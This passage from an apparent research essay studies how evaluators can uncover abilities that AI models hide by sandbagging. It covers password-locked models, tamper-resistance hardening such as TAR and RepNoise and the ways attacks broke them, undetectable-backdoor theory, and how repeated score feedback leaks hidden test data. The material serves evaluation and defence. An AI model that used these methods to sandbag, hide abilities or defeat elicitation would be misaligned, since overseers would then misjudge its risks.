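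Experimental results are consistent with this. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, and found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many parameters could be trained. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't store much new knowledge, so most of the improvement from training so few presumably came from knowledge the model already had.

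An evaluator that sees a large jump in performance after one or two demonstrations has good evidence that it has uncovered an existing ability, if the answer format and simple memorisation can't explain the jump. Slow improvement is more ambiguous, because if a developer had made an ability hard to unlock, the model might need so much training that the ability would look newly taught.

### Does it matter what the data contains?

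Redwood Research reported in 2026 that many model organisms, including many it had built to replicate earlier studies, lose their planted behaviour when trained on data unrelated to that behaviour. The data could be as simple as pirate-style answers to ordinary questions.

Results of this kind vary a great deal. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Pirate training completely removed the backdoor from one version of the model without substantially reducing its usefulness. More conventional training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed it from that version too, but failed on a version that had been given its backdoor through different training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found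 that the results of tools for interpreting a model's internal workings also depended strongly on how researchers had trained the model organism.

A successful elicitation may reveal more about the model organism than about the method. In *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, the models sandbagged because their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, told them to. Training restored their performance only because it made them worse at following the system prompt. Basani, Tan and Li warn more generally in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* that fine-tuning may erase the deception an auditor wants to measure and create an illusion of success.

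Fragile locks could explain some of the early results on password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of their four tasks, although those answers shouldn't have taught the model to do better. The effect was much too small to explain their main findings, but it's a sign that almost any training can weaken a lock.

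Fragility explains less about the auditing game. If Cedar and Oak had been fragile enough for any training to unlock them, anti-refusal training should have raised their scores, but it didn't. One demonstration was enough for Oak, but it had to come from the hacking challenges themselves, so the content of the data clearly mattered.

These experiments weren't designed to test whether the data also had to be secret. Greenblatt and colleagues took their problems mainly from public datasets and used different portions of the same datasets to lock and unlock each model, so the locking data was the same kind as the elicitation data. Fine-tuning still unlocked the models, but nobody had tried to use that similarity to make them resist fine-tuning. The red team in the auditing game could have looked up the public benchmark questions, but it didn't train its sandbagging models on them, and it finished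 those models before fine-tuning became part of the game.

The studies give a good estimate of the score when the developer hasn't seen the elicitation set. On many tasks, a few demonstrations bring the score close to the model's full ability. None of the three studies tested what happens when the developer has seen the set, which would require giving a red team the evaluator's examples in advance and having it harden a model against them. The results therefore don't show whether keeping the set private adds almost nothing to the score or almost all of the hidden ability.

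Keeping the data private would take less work if four good solutions work nearly as well as 512. The evaluator wouldn't need an elicitation set of 200, and an expert could write a new set for every model, at least for tasks with long answers. But the figure of four comes from models that nobody had trained to resist elicitation, and a model with that training might need many more.

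## What happens when the other side knows the data in advance?

Researchers have studied this question most closely with the roles reversed, where a developer hardens a downloadable (*open-weight*) model against outsiders who might retrain it for harmful purposes. The developer prepares with the kind of data it expects them to use. Much like an evaluator, the outsider receives a finished model and fine-tunes it to bring out something the developer has suppressed.

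An honest company wants the harmful ability gone for everyone, while a company that sandbags wants to keep using it. Keeping an ability intact while making it resist fine-tuning is probably harder than suppressing it altogether, so these experiments may overstate what a sandbagging developer could do.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a hardening method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from producing knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, even after an outsider had fine-tuned it.

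TAR begins with a simple safeguard that scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text. The researchers then simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, each of which updates the weights once. They measure how well the attack worked on other hazardous text, then adjust the weights from before the attack so that it would have worked less well. They repeat this 750 times with different simulated attacks.

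In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L is high when the attack has worked, and E is the average over simulated attacks. R is high when the model has lost general ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

The choice of L mattered a lot. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's prediction errors, the model learned to spoil only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding *entropy* worked better. Entropy is highest when the attacked model spreads its next-word predictions evenly over its whole vocabulary.

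TAR lowers the average success of the attacks, so individual attacks can still work. The biosecurity experiments used six simulated attacks, and one that succeeds completely adds only a sixth of its loss to the average. An evaluator who tries several kinds of training and keeps the highest score could benefit if one of them still works.

On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, the TAR model's score rose to 35.2% on average. After the same attacks, models with four other safeguards scored between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%.

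Tamirisa and colleagues describe many of the 26 attacks as unseen in training, but they mostly mean that the protocols were unseen, with different learning rates, batch sizes or *optimisers* (the rules that turn errors into weight updates). Twenty used a hazardous dataset that TAR had already trained against, and four more used general text from its training, either alone or combined with that dataset. Only two used a dataset that was new to TAR. It outperformed the other methods on those as well, but two attacks are too few to show much about how it handles unfamiliar data.

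### What is it worth to foresee an attack?

One of the paper's comparisons comes close to measuring the value of secrecy directly. An attack that trained partly on harmless text and partly on hazardous text had broken early versions of TAR. When the researchers left this attack out of the simulations, the attack raised the model's biosecurity score to 58.7%. When they included it, the score reached only 29.7%.

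The original model scored 45.5 percentage points above chance. The attack recovered 74% of that margin when the developer had not foreseen it, but only 10% when the developer had. Hiding the attack from the developer would therefore have raised the fine-tuned model's score by 29 percentage points.

The developer didn't need to know the details of the attack. The simulated version lasted 64 steps, while the real attack lasted 500 and split its steps differently between the two kinds of text. Preparing for this attack also helped against the others, lowering the average score after all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%.

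Even so, TAR's developers left out many sensible protocols. They found that LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, largely broke the safeguard. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that only two of the attacks used LoRA, so most of the problem did not show in the average.

Qi and colleagues also broke TAR with a very small change to one of its own test attacks. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps instead of the original 30, then slowly lowered it. They used the same hazardous dataset the developer had prepared for, yet the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy.

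They found this weakness by plotting the training loss, which spiked in the first few steps. TAR appeared to work by causing very large weight updates that ruined the attacked model, and starting the training more gently avoided them. An evaluator could look for the same spike without knowing how the developer had hardened the model. TAR also damaged the model in more obvious ways. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions. A developer trying to hide an ability could hardly hand over a model in that state.

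These results suggest that I was too quick to dismiss the value of keeping the protocol secret. An unfamiliar protocol can be very effective against a model that someone has hardened against a different one. But this advantage may not last, because a developer that learns about the protocol can add it to the next round of simulations. Knowing the protocols doesn't guarantee that hardening will succeed, though. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model organism that resisted further training only partially, even though its creators knew how evaluators would try to elicit its abilities.

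### The order of the data

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues reran three of its attacks on the published model, using the original code, data and settings. They ran each 1,000-step attack five times, each time with a different *random seed*, a number that determines a program's random choices, including the order in which it shuffles the training examples.

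The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score to about 45%. Some reruns gave similar results, but for all three attacks, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the results at 1,000 steps depended on the shuffling order. They traced the problem to a Hugging Face software component that feeds data to several processors at once. It had been replacing the seeds they chose with a default seed, so they had tested the model only on shuffling orders it had already trained against during hardening.

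After they fixed the fault, their own tests showed the variation that Qi and colleagues had seen. In nearly all the attacks, the safeguard still gave consistent results across different orders for the first 500 steps. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and its main results average three runs with different seeds.

The project had another data problem. The general text meant to preserve TAR's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology material the model was supposed to lose. Qi and colleagues raised the first published model's biosecurity score from about 25% to above 45% without any fine-tuning, by putting the questions in Llama's usual chat format and taking the answers from its full replies. A corrected version no longer had this weakness.

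Seeds also mattered for RepNoise, a defence from *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. The original code didn't shuffle the attacker's data, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at two learning rates made the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

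Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They reran the whole RepNoise method with three different seeds, so some of the spread may come from the hardening rather than the attack. The resulting models gave harmful answers to 16%, 44% and 37% of test questions after one attack, and 10%, 46% and 42% after another. The first seed alone would have made the defence look strong. Results for their own defence, BECON, varied much less, at 25–27% after the first attack and 33–34% after the second.

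### What can an evaluator gain by reshuffling?

Shuffling the elicitation set helps only if the hardened model responds differently to different orders. An evaluator can easily shuffle the set after the handover, and nobody could guess the order in advance. There are 200! ways to order 200 examples, a number with 375 digits, compared with 120 outcomes in the ten-kinds example.

Suppose a random order of the training data has probability p of overcoming the hardening. If the evaluator runs the training n times, each with a new random order, and keeps the best score, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five runs, that chance is 83% if p is 30% but only 23% if p is 5%. If p is zero, reshuffling cannot help.

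TAR at 500 steps was close to that last case. At 1,000 steps, Qi and colleagues saw at least one success in each of three sets of five runs. Assuming all three attacks had the same p, this result had less than a 5% chance of occurring if p was below about 9%. If p was 9%, an evaluator would need 32 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is practical when each run uses a small elicitation set but not when each is a long reinforcement learning run.

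Reshuffling can be informative even if most runs fail. A model that lacks the ability would be unlikely to score 20% with one order and 80% with another, so one large jump is good evidence that the ability was there. Smaller differences need more care because, on 200 tasks, chance alone can make the best of five scores about three points too high for a model that solves 20% of them.

A developer can prepare for reshuffling by hardening its model against many random orders of the examples. I would therefore use reshuffling as an easy check for brittle hardening, but not as a substitute for keeping the examples private.

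### New examples or a new source?

If an elicitation set leaks, the evaluator could write more examples of the same kind or look for a different kind. Rosati and colleagues ran experiments that bear on this choice, using BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm. In one test, they left five categories out of the hardening and then attacked the model. Each attack used 1,000 examples from one omitted category. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the hardened model scored no more than 0.14 after any attack, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for an undefended model.

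They also hardened a model on 5,000 randomly selected examples and attacked it with 5,000 others. The hardened model scored at most 0.12, while the undefended model scored up to 0.76. An evaluator who replaced a leaked set with new examples from the same source would have gained almost nothing against hardening like this.

RepNoise failed, however, against data from a different source, HEx-PHI, which is another collection of harmful questions. Hardening on harmful questions also gave no protection against training on toxic text. The HEx-PHI result is encouraging for evaluators because two collections can cover the same subject and still differ enough that the hardening fails. A developer may be able to list the likely subjects but would struggle to obtain every collection that somebody might write about them.

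There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, Nguyen and colleagues report that the filtered BeaverTails data from the RepNoise work had overlapping portions for hardening, attacks and evaluation, so RepNoise may have looked better against "unseen" examples than it was. Second, when they built separate portions for their own method, BECON, it did carry over to a new source. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, including 100 harmful ones from a different collection, PureBad-100. The BECON model then gave harmful answers 2.5–3.0% of the time, compared with 11.3–15.8% for a model without special hardening. This was a fairly mild attack, since 90% of the examples were harmless, but it suggests that a change of source may not always be enough to defeat hardening.

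More training can also make up for the developer's knowledge of the data. BECON makes the training loss nearly flat around the released weights, so that each step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as slowing the attack rather than preventing it. They tested three defences by fine-tuning only on harmful BeaverTails examples, and measured the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes over the data:

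| Passes over the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

Each figure comes from a single seed, and RepNoise's 15.7% after 20 passes rose to 44% and 37% with other seeds. The comparison also puts TAR at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it mainly to restrict weapons knowledge and reported only a modest benefit for refusing harmful requests. But all three defences had largely failed by 100 passes, even though the attack data came from the same source as the hardening data.

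An evaluator that can train for a long time may depend less on secrecy than one limited to a few hundred steps. However, the developer can also prepare for longer training. Models hardened with TAR resisted for longer when the simulated attacks had more steps, although the hardening also took more compute. Long training also has a drawback for the evaluator, because it is more likely to teach the model something new.

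### Knowledge that was never there

TAR and RepNoise are meant to remove harmful knowledge, but Qi and colleagues found strong evidence that much of it remains. They fine-tuned the TAR model only on the general text that its developers had used to preserve its ordinary abilities, and it regained most of its biosecurity score. RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, although Rosati and colleagues had reported that it could withstand attacks of this type. Because the training data contained nothing hazardous, the knowledge must have still been in the models.

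*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. If the filtering works, the model has no hidden hazardous knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out, and anyone who wants it to have that knowledge must supply it.

Resistance that comes from filtering data doesn't depend on guessing which examples someone will use for fine-tuning. A developer that has filtered its data properly gains nothing by seeing the elicitation set, so keeping that set secret adds little. A low score would also accurately reflect what the model knows, because the model never learned the material. The measurement set should still stay private.

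Filtering doesn't help a developer that wants to hide an ability while keeping it. It also works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can leave texts about particular pathogens out of the training data, but a model could work out how to attack a computer network from ordinary programming knowledge, which nobody would want to remove.

An evaluator can't tell from a low score whether a developer has filtered the knowledge out or merely suppressed it. Training the model on unrelated data offers a partial check. If the score rises sharply afterwards, the knowledge was there, and the evaluator should doubt any claim that the developer filtered it out. If the score stays low, the model may lack the knowledge, or the suppression may be strong enough to withstand the training.

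### Clean data and independent draws

Research on removing backdoors relies on an assumption very similar to the evaluator's. In image recognition, an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning part of the training data, for example by adding a small pattern to some images and mislabeling them. The pattern then triggers the backdoor.

The defender usually has a small set of trusted images. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) describes one method that removes the neurons least active on these clean images, then fine-tunes the model on the same images. Such defences typically assume that the defender has clean data equal to about 5% of the training set, according to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025).

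The amount of clean data a defender has can change a defence's results considerably. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied backdoor defences to models without a backdoor to see what the defences did by themselves. Pruning and fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but only 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

The defender's choice of images also has to be independent of the attacker's. Suppose there are 50,000 training images, the attacker poisons 5,000 of them, and the defender receives clean copies of 2,500. If both choose randomly and independently, the attacker will also have chosen about 250 of the defender's images. But if both programs shuffle the same list with the same default seed and take images from the top, the attacker will have chosen all 2,500.

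All the defender's copies could still be clean, with the correct label and no added pattern. But the experiment would test the defence only on images that the attacker had used to plant the backdoor, rather than on an ordinary sample. That could make removal look easier or harder than it is.

A mistake like this is easy to miss. TAR's seed fault created the same kind of dependence between hardening and testing, and it was found only after outsiders reran the attacks. Xu and colleagues found a different hidden default in BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark for these defences. For three of its sixteen attacks, the settings scheduled the first learning-rate reduction for the end of training, so it never happened. The poisoned models started out unusually inaccurate, and some defences then appeared to improve them.

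A developer could know the evaluation data in advance even if the evaluator leaked none of it. If the evaluator selects 200 problems from a public collection using a common tool's default seed, a developer that runs the same tool on the same collection will get the same 200. The evaluator can avoid this by generating a new seed after the developer hands over the model and keeping that seed secret at least until scoring is finished.

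## When does private data fail even though it stays secret?

Keeping the elicitation set secret stops a developer from preparing for those examples, but fine-tuning can still miss a hidden ability for reasons unrelated to a leak. Redwood Research worries more about these mundane failures than about models cleverly resisting their training, and its argument for fine-tuning shows where they can occur.

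The argument assumes that a model sandbagging on the measurement set also sandbags on the elicitation set, that training penalises this, and that the penalty removes the behaviour from both. Secrecy mainly protects the first assumption, but a model can sandbag on the measurement set and not on the elicitation set even when nobody has seen the examples.

### A skill in the wrong half

Evaluators usually rely on splitting tasks at random. If the two sets are drawn from one large pool, any kind of task on which the model sandbags should appear in both. With a small pool, that kind of task may appear in only one set. In Redwood's example, ten dangerous tasks are split five and five, and the model hides only its skill at collusion.

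If the only collusion task ends up in the measurement set, training doesn't affect the sandbagging. If it ends up in the elicitation set, training may well bring out the skill, but the evaluator has no collusion task left to measure it with. To get a meaningful score, the evaluator needs at least two collusion tasks and has to deliberately put one in each set.

A larger pool solves only part of the problem. Suppose that 4 of the outside evaluator's 400 tasks involve collusion. The chance that all four land in the measurement set is about 6%. But on average, two of the 200 measurement tasks involve collusion, so failing both lowers the overall score by less than one percentage point, well within the 5.5-point margin of error. An evaluator that looks only at the overall score couldn't tell whether the training had worked on collusion. It would do better to split the tasks for each skill separately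 and include enough of them to score each skill on its own.

Some evaluators deliberately train the model on different tasks from the ones they measure, because training on the measured task can teach the skill. Redwood's example is a test of whether a model can evade safety testing by misbehaving only when it sees the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, could probably learn this from examples, so success after training would be little evidence that the model already had the skill. Training on different tasks avoids that problem, but the model may then sandbag only on the measured ones.

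Oak, the model that hid only its hacking ability in the auditing game, is a good example. Taylor and colleagues found that training it on one demonstration from a set of general reasoning tasks raised its score on those tasks by 7 percentage points but did not improve its hacking score. The blue team had tried the same thing during the game, and the lack of improvement helped persuade the team that Oak was harmless.

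A model that hides a single skill risks being noticed, since one weak score among many strong ones looks odd. But evaluators can notice this only if they know roughly what score to expect. Redwood's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector, where nobody has a good idea of what score would be normal.

There is also evidence that the training tasks needn't resemble the measured ones. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edited the internal activity of eleven password-locked models and recovered 94–101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance. An edit fitted on grade-school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding. However, the right edit differed depending on whether the researchers had made the model sandbag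 through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Unrelated tasks may therefore be enough when one mechanism hides all the capabilities, but Oak shows that an evaluator can't count on this.

### Demonstrations that are worse than the model

Training on demonstrations penalises sandbagging only if the demonstrations are better than the sandbagged answers, and it brings out the model's full ability only if they are about as good as its best work. Suppose the suspect model can solve 80% of the tasks, but the evaluator's demonstrations come from a weaker model that solves 50%. Once the suspect model imitates them perfectly, including the mistakes, nothing in the training pushes its score above 50%. More demonstrations of the same quality won't help. This is consistent with what Greenblatt and colleagues found when they used demonstrations from a weaker model.

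Correct demonstrations can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked model on reference explanations of what is wrong with a piece of code, and it still did much worse than it did with the password. They think this was because reinforcement learning had made the model better at the task than it could become by imitating those explanations. Training on answers from the strong model whose behaviour they had locked away nearly closed the gap, but a real evaluator wouldn't have those answers.

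Human experts can stay ahead of a model for a while by working slowly. Redwood points out that a person can spend a week demonstrating a task that an AI agent does in five minutes. But even good human work may be a poor example for an AI to copy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts might make them worse. Taylor and colleagues similarly worry that reasoning models' distinctive ways of thinking could suffer from training on another model's demonstrations.

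For open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can write a good enough demonstration. Reinforcement learning needs only a reliable judge of the results, but Taylor and colleagues note that it can also fail if a model underperforms so consistently that there are too few good attempts to reward.

### What training may leave in place

Redwood argues plausibly that training that penalises sandbagging should remove it, because "don't sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "don't refuse", and a model shouldn't need many examples to learn it. Single demonstrations have worked on password-locked models, which supports this. But multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, so an evaluator that has only a few dozen could stop too early and conclude that the model lacks the ability.

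Those models may also have been easier to unlock than a model that came to sandbag on its own, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained for strong performance on the same tasks they then locked. If so, unlocking such a model would take more samples than they needed.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can fail in a less obvious way if the model can distinguish its own writing from somebody else's. During training, the model predicts each word of a solution that somebody else wrote, but during the test it continues text that it wrote itself. It could therefore imitate the demonstrations faithfully and keep sandbagging whenever it detects its own writing. Redwood, which takes this point from the researcher Fabien Roger, thinks models may well be able to make this distinction, because they can detect words they would have been unlikely to choose.

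An evaluator could respond by mixing human and model writing unpredictably within each demonstration. It could also compare how well the model predicts correct solutions with how well it produces them. If training greatly improves the model's predictions while the test score stays flat, the evaluator shouldn't assume the low score reflects what the model can do.

This kind of training may be unable to bring out some abilities. Redwood imagines a model that keeps a memory as it works and can learn a new job over a month, even though its developer trained it only over periods of days. If the longer-term ability arose by generalisation, nobody may know how to train for it directly. Experiments with model organisms wouldn't reveal this problem, because they can only test whether training recovers abilities that researchers already know how to bring out.

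### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A password-locked model is a backdoored model whose trigger switches an ability on. Some theoretical results on what a defender can guarantee about backdoors in general hold no matter how well the defender hides its data.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company wants to be able to change the classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly, using a secret key. They prove two main results:

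- The company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that, without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries the original and the backdoored version can find even one input on which they differ. This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a basic assumption of cryptography.
- For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the customer has all the weights and the training data. This rests on stronger assumptions about the difficulty of particular mathematical problems.

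Two later papers extend these results. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) shows that the guarantee for customers with full access to the model also holds for modern architectures, including the transformers used in today's language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

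If a developer could hide a dangerous ability in this way, writing more private prompts wouldn't help, because the evaluator would have no realistic chance of finding the key. Fine-tuning doesn't need the key, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same output on every input and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. This holds for any training data and any loss function, so keeping the data secret wouldn't help.

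In practice, an evaluator would easily spot a model like this. Training would leave both the weights and the loss unchanged, which is a good reason to distrust a low score. The evaluator could also try adding a little random noise to all the weights before training. The conversion protects against a change to any single weight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would survive changes to all of them at once.

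A more worrying model would look normal under full inspection, respond normally to training and still keep its backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well their backdoors for simple networks could survive gradient descent. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of one of these backdoors, but its tests didn't include further training.

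### Catching a backdoor in the act

Because a defender can't always tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask an easier question. Given one particular input, can the defender tell whether it activates a backdoor? They turn this into a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function from an agreed class of functions.
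2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to the honest function on the trigger, and may differ from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

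The attacker must choose the honest function before it learns the trigger. Suppose it could choose afterward, and that every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. The attacker could then pick an honest function that answers yes only to the trigger, and a backdoored one that answers yes only to some other random input. In either case, the defender would almost always see a function that answers no to the input it was given and yes to one other random input, so it could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

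With the random trigger, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class. This measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination of yes and no. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power fails with a probability roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the point where it does no better than guessing.

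The defender draws a sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses those labels to predict what the answer should be on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor.

For example, suppose a class has a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor changes one answer in 1,000. The proof uses samples of 200 inputs, and each sample has about an 18% chance of including a changed answer. Voting over many samples makes the bad ones unlikely to decide the result, and the defender wins at least 85% of the time. If the backdoor changes only one answer in 10,000, the samples can be ten times larger, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. A very small backdoor is easier to catch because the rest of the function gives the defender more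 reliable information.

This method can take an impractically long time, so the paper also considers defenders with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in a class from examples, the class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any program that runs in a reasonable time, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. That result assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

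Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation in their proof, although a dishonest developer could in principle build it deliberately. The backdoor trigger in their game is chosen at random, but they point out that a model which behaves well only in training wouldn't have to work with a random trigger. Neither would a developer that chooses which tasks its model will fail. Drawing the elicitation set at random after the handover doesn't fix this, because it randomizes only which tasks the evaluator checks, and the developer has still chosen which ones the model fails.

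### What do correct answers add?

The evaluator has correct answers from elsewhere, whereas the defender in Christiano's game sees only labels from the function under suspicion. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out this difference between the game and their own work, some of which uses correctly labelled examples.

Their paper also replies to the 2022 result on undetectable backdoors by showing that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The three answers are all correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common final answer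 makes an error very unlikely.

The proofs need no assumption about how the attacker built the model, but they cover only certain tasks, such as those where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. The approach combines the model's answers and requires them to be right on most inputs, so it can't correct a model that sandbags on every hacking challenge. It's also hard to see how the answers to hacking challenges could have such a simple mathematical structure.

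Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result for defenders. It covers attackers who install a backdoor only by labelling training examples according to whether they contain the trigger. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. In the proof, the defender does this by running the attacker's training procedure on the defender's examples. It follows that an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

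Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule relied on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem is relevant to password-locked models because researchers usually make them from labelled examples. But an evaluator has the wrong kind of labels, since it knows the correct solution to a hacking challenge and not which prompts would unlock the model. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, rather than detecting or removing the backdoor, and it excludes developers that write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness in training.

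None of these theorems settles whether fine-tuning on correct answers will reveal a hidden ability. Fine-tuning can work even when a backdoor is undetectable, because training may raise the score without the evaluator finding the backdoor. A proof that fine-tuning can fail without warning would have to describe a model that keeps an ability, still hides it after training on correct answers, and looks normal throughout. Proving that fine-tuning is reliable would require an upper bound on how many correct answers it takes to bring out an ability the model already has. That bound would have to be well below the number needed to teach the skill to a model that lacked it. Otherwise, a high score would reveal little about what the suspect model could do before the training.

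## How much do published scores reveal about hidden data?

An evaluator that keeps its tasks hidden still reveals something about them whenever it reports a score. The developer can change its model in response, submit the new version, see whether the score has changed, and repeat. *Adaptive reuse* means testing again on the same hidden data after earlier scores have influenced the model. It doesn't require a leak, and the developer may not intend it.

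The model may come to fit the 200 tasks in the measurement set rather than tasks of that kind in general. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in machine-learning competitions, where contestants want high scores. The same mathematics applies when a developer wants a low score to hide an ability.

### A hundred models, with and without feedback

Suppose that a developer finishes 100 models before the evaluator scores any of them. The models can't have adapted to the scores, so the only problem is luck, since one of the 100 may happen to do unusually well or badly on these particular tasks. For k models fixed in advance and n randomly drawn tasks, the chance that any measured score differs from the model's true score by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to d, the permitted chance of failure, gives

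ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

With n = 200 and d = 0.05, the margin is about 0.10 for one model, 0.14 for 100 models and 0.18 for 10,000. Testing more models widens the margin only slowly because k appears inside a logarithm. The earlier margin of 5.5 percentage points was narrower because it assumed a true score of 80%, whereas this one holds for any true score.

Feedback changes this. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where contestants receive the test questions without the answers and can submit repeatedly. For yes-or-no questions, the attack works as follows:

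1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 200 questions, 100 random lists would produce a final list that scores about 65%, and 400 would produce one that scores about 78%. The same method would get 50% on new questions, because the contestant knows nothing about the subject. Reversing every final answer would put the score on the original questions just as far below 50%.

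Blum and Hardt prove that the error from this attack can be of order √(k/n) for k submissions and n questions, so it grows with the square root of the number of submissions rather than with its logarithm. Rounding the scores offers little protection, because the proof still holds when each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, or about 7 percentage points for 200 questions.

### Counting the bits

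A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(201) ≈ 7.65 bits of information. The answers to 200 yes-or-no questions can contain 200 bits, so a contestant needs at least 27 scores to determine them all.

In practice it would take more, because scores near the middle are much more common than extreme ones. If the correct answers are random, a score carries about 4.9 bits on average, which raises the minimum to 42 for answer lists chosen in advance. A contestant with no mathematical skill could do it with 200 scores by submitting one list, then changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls.

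The limit of 7.65 bits applies only to a plain count of correct answers. *Log-loss* is a score that depends on how much probability the contestant gave to each correct answer. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows that a single log-loss score can reveal every answer in a test set of any size if the contestant chooses the probabilities so that each possible answer key would produce a different score.

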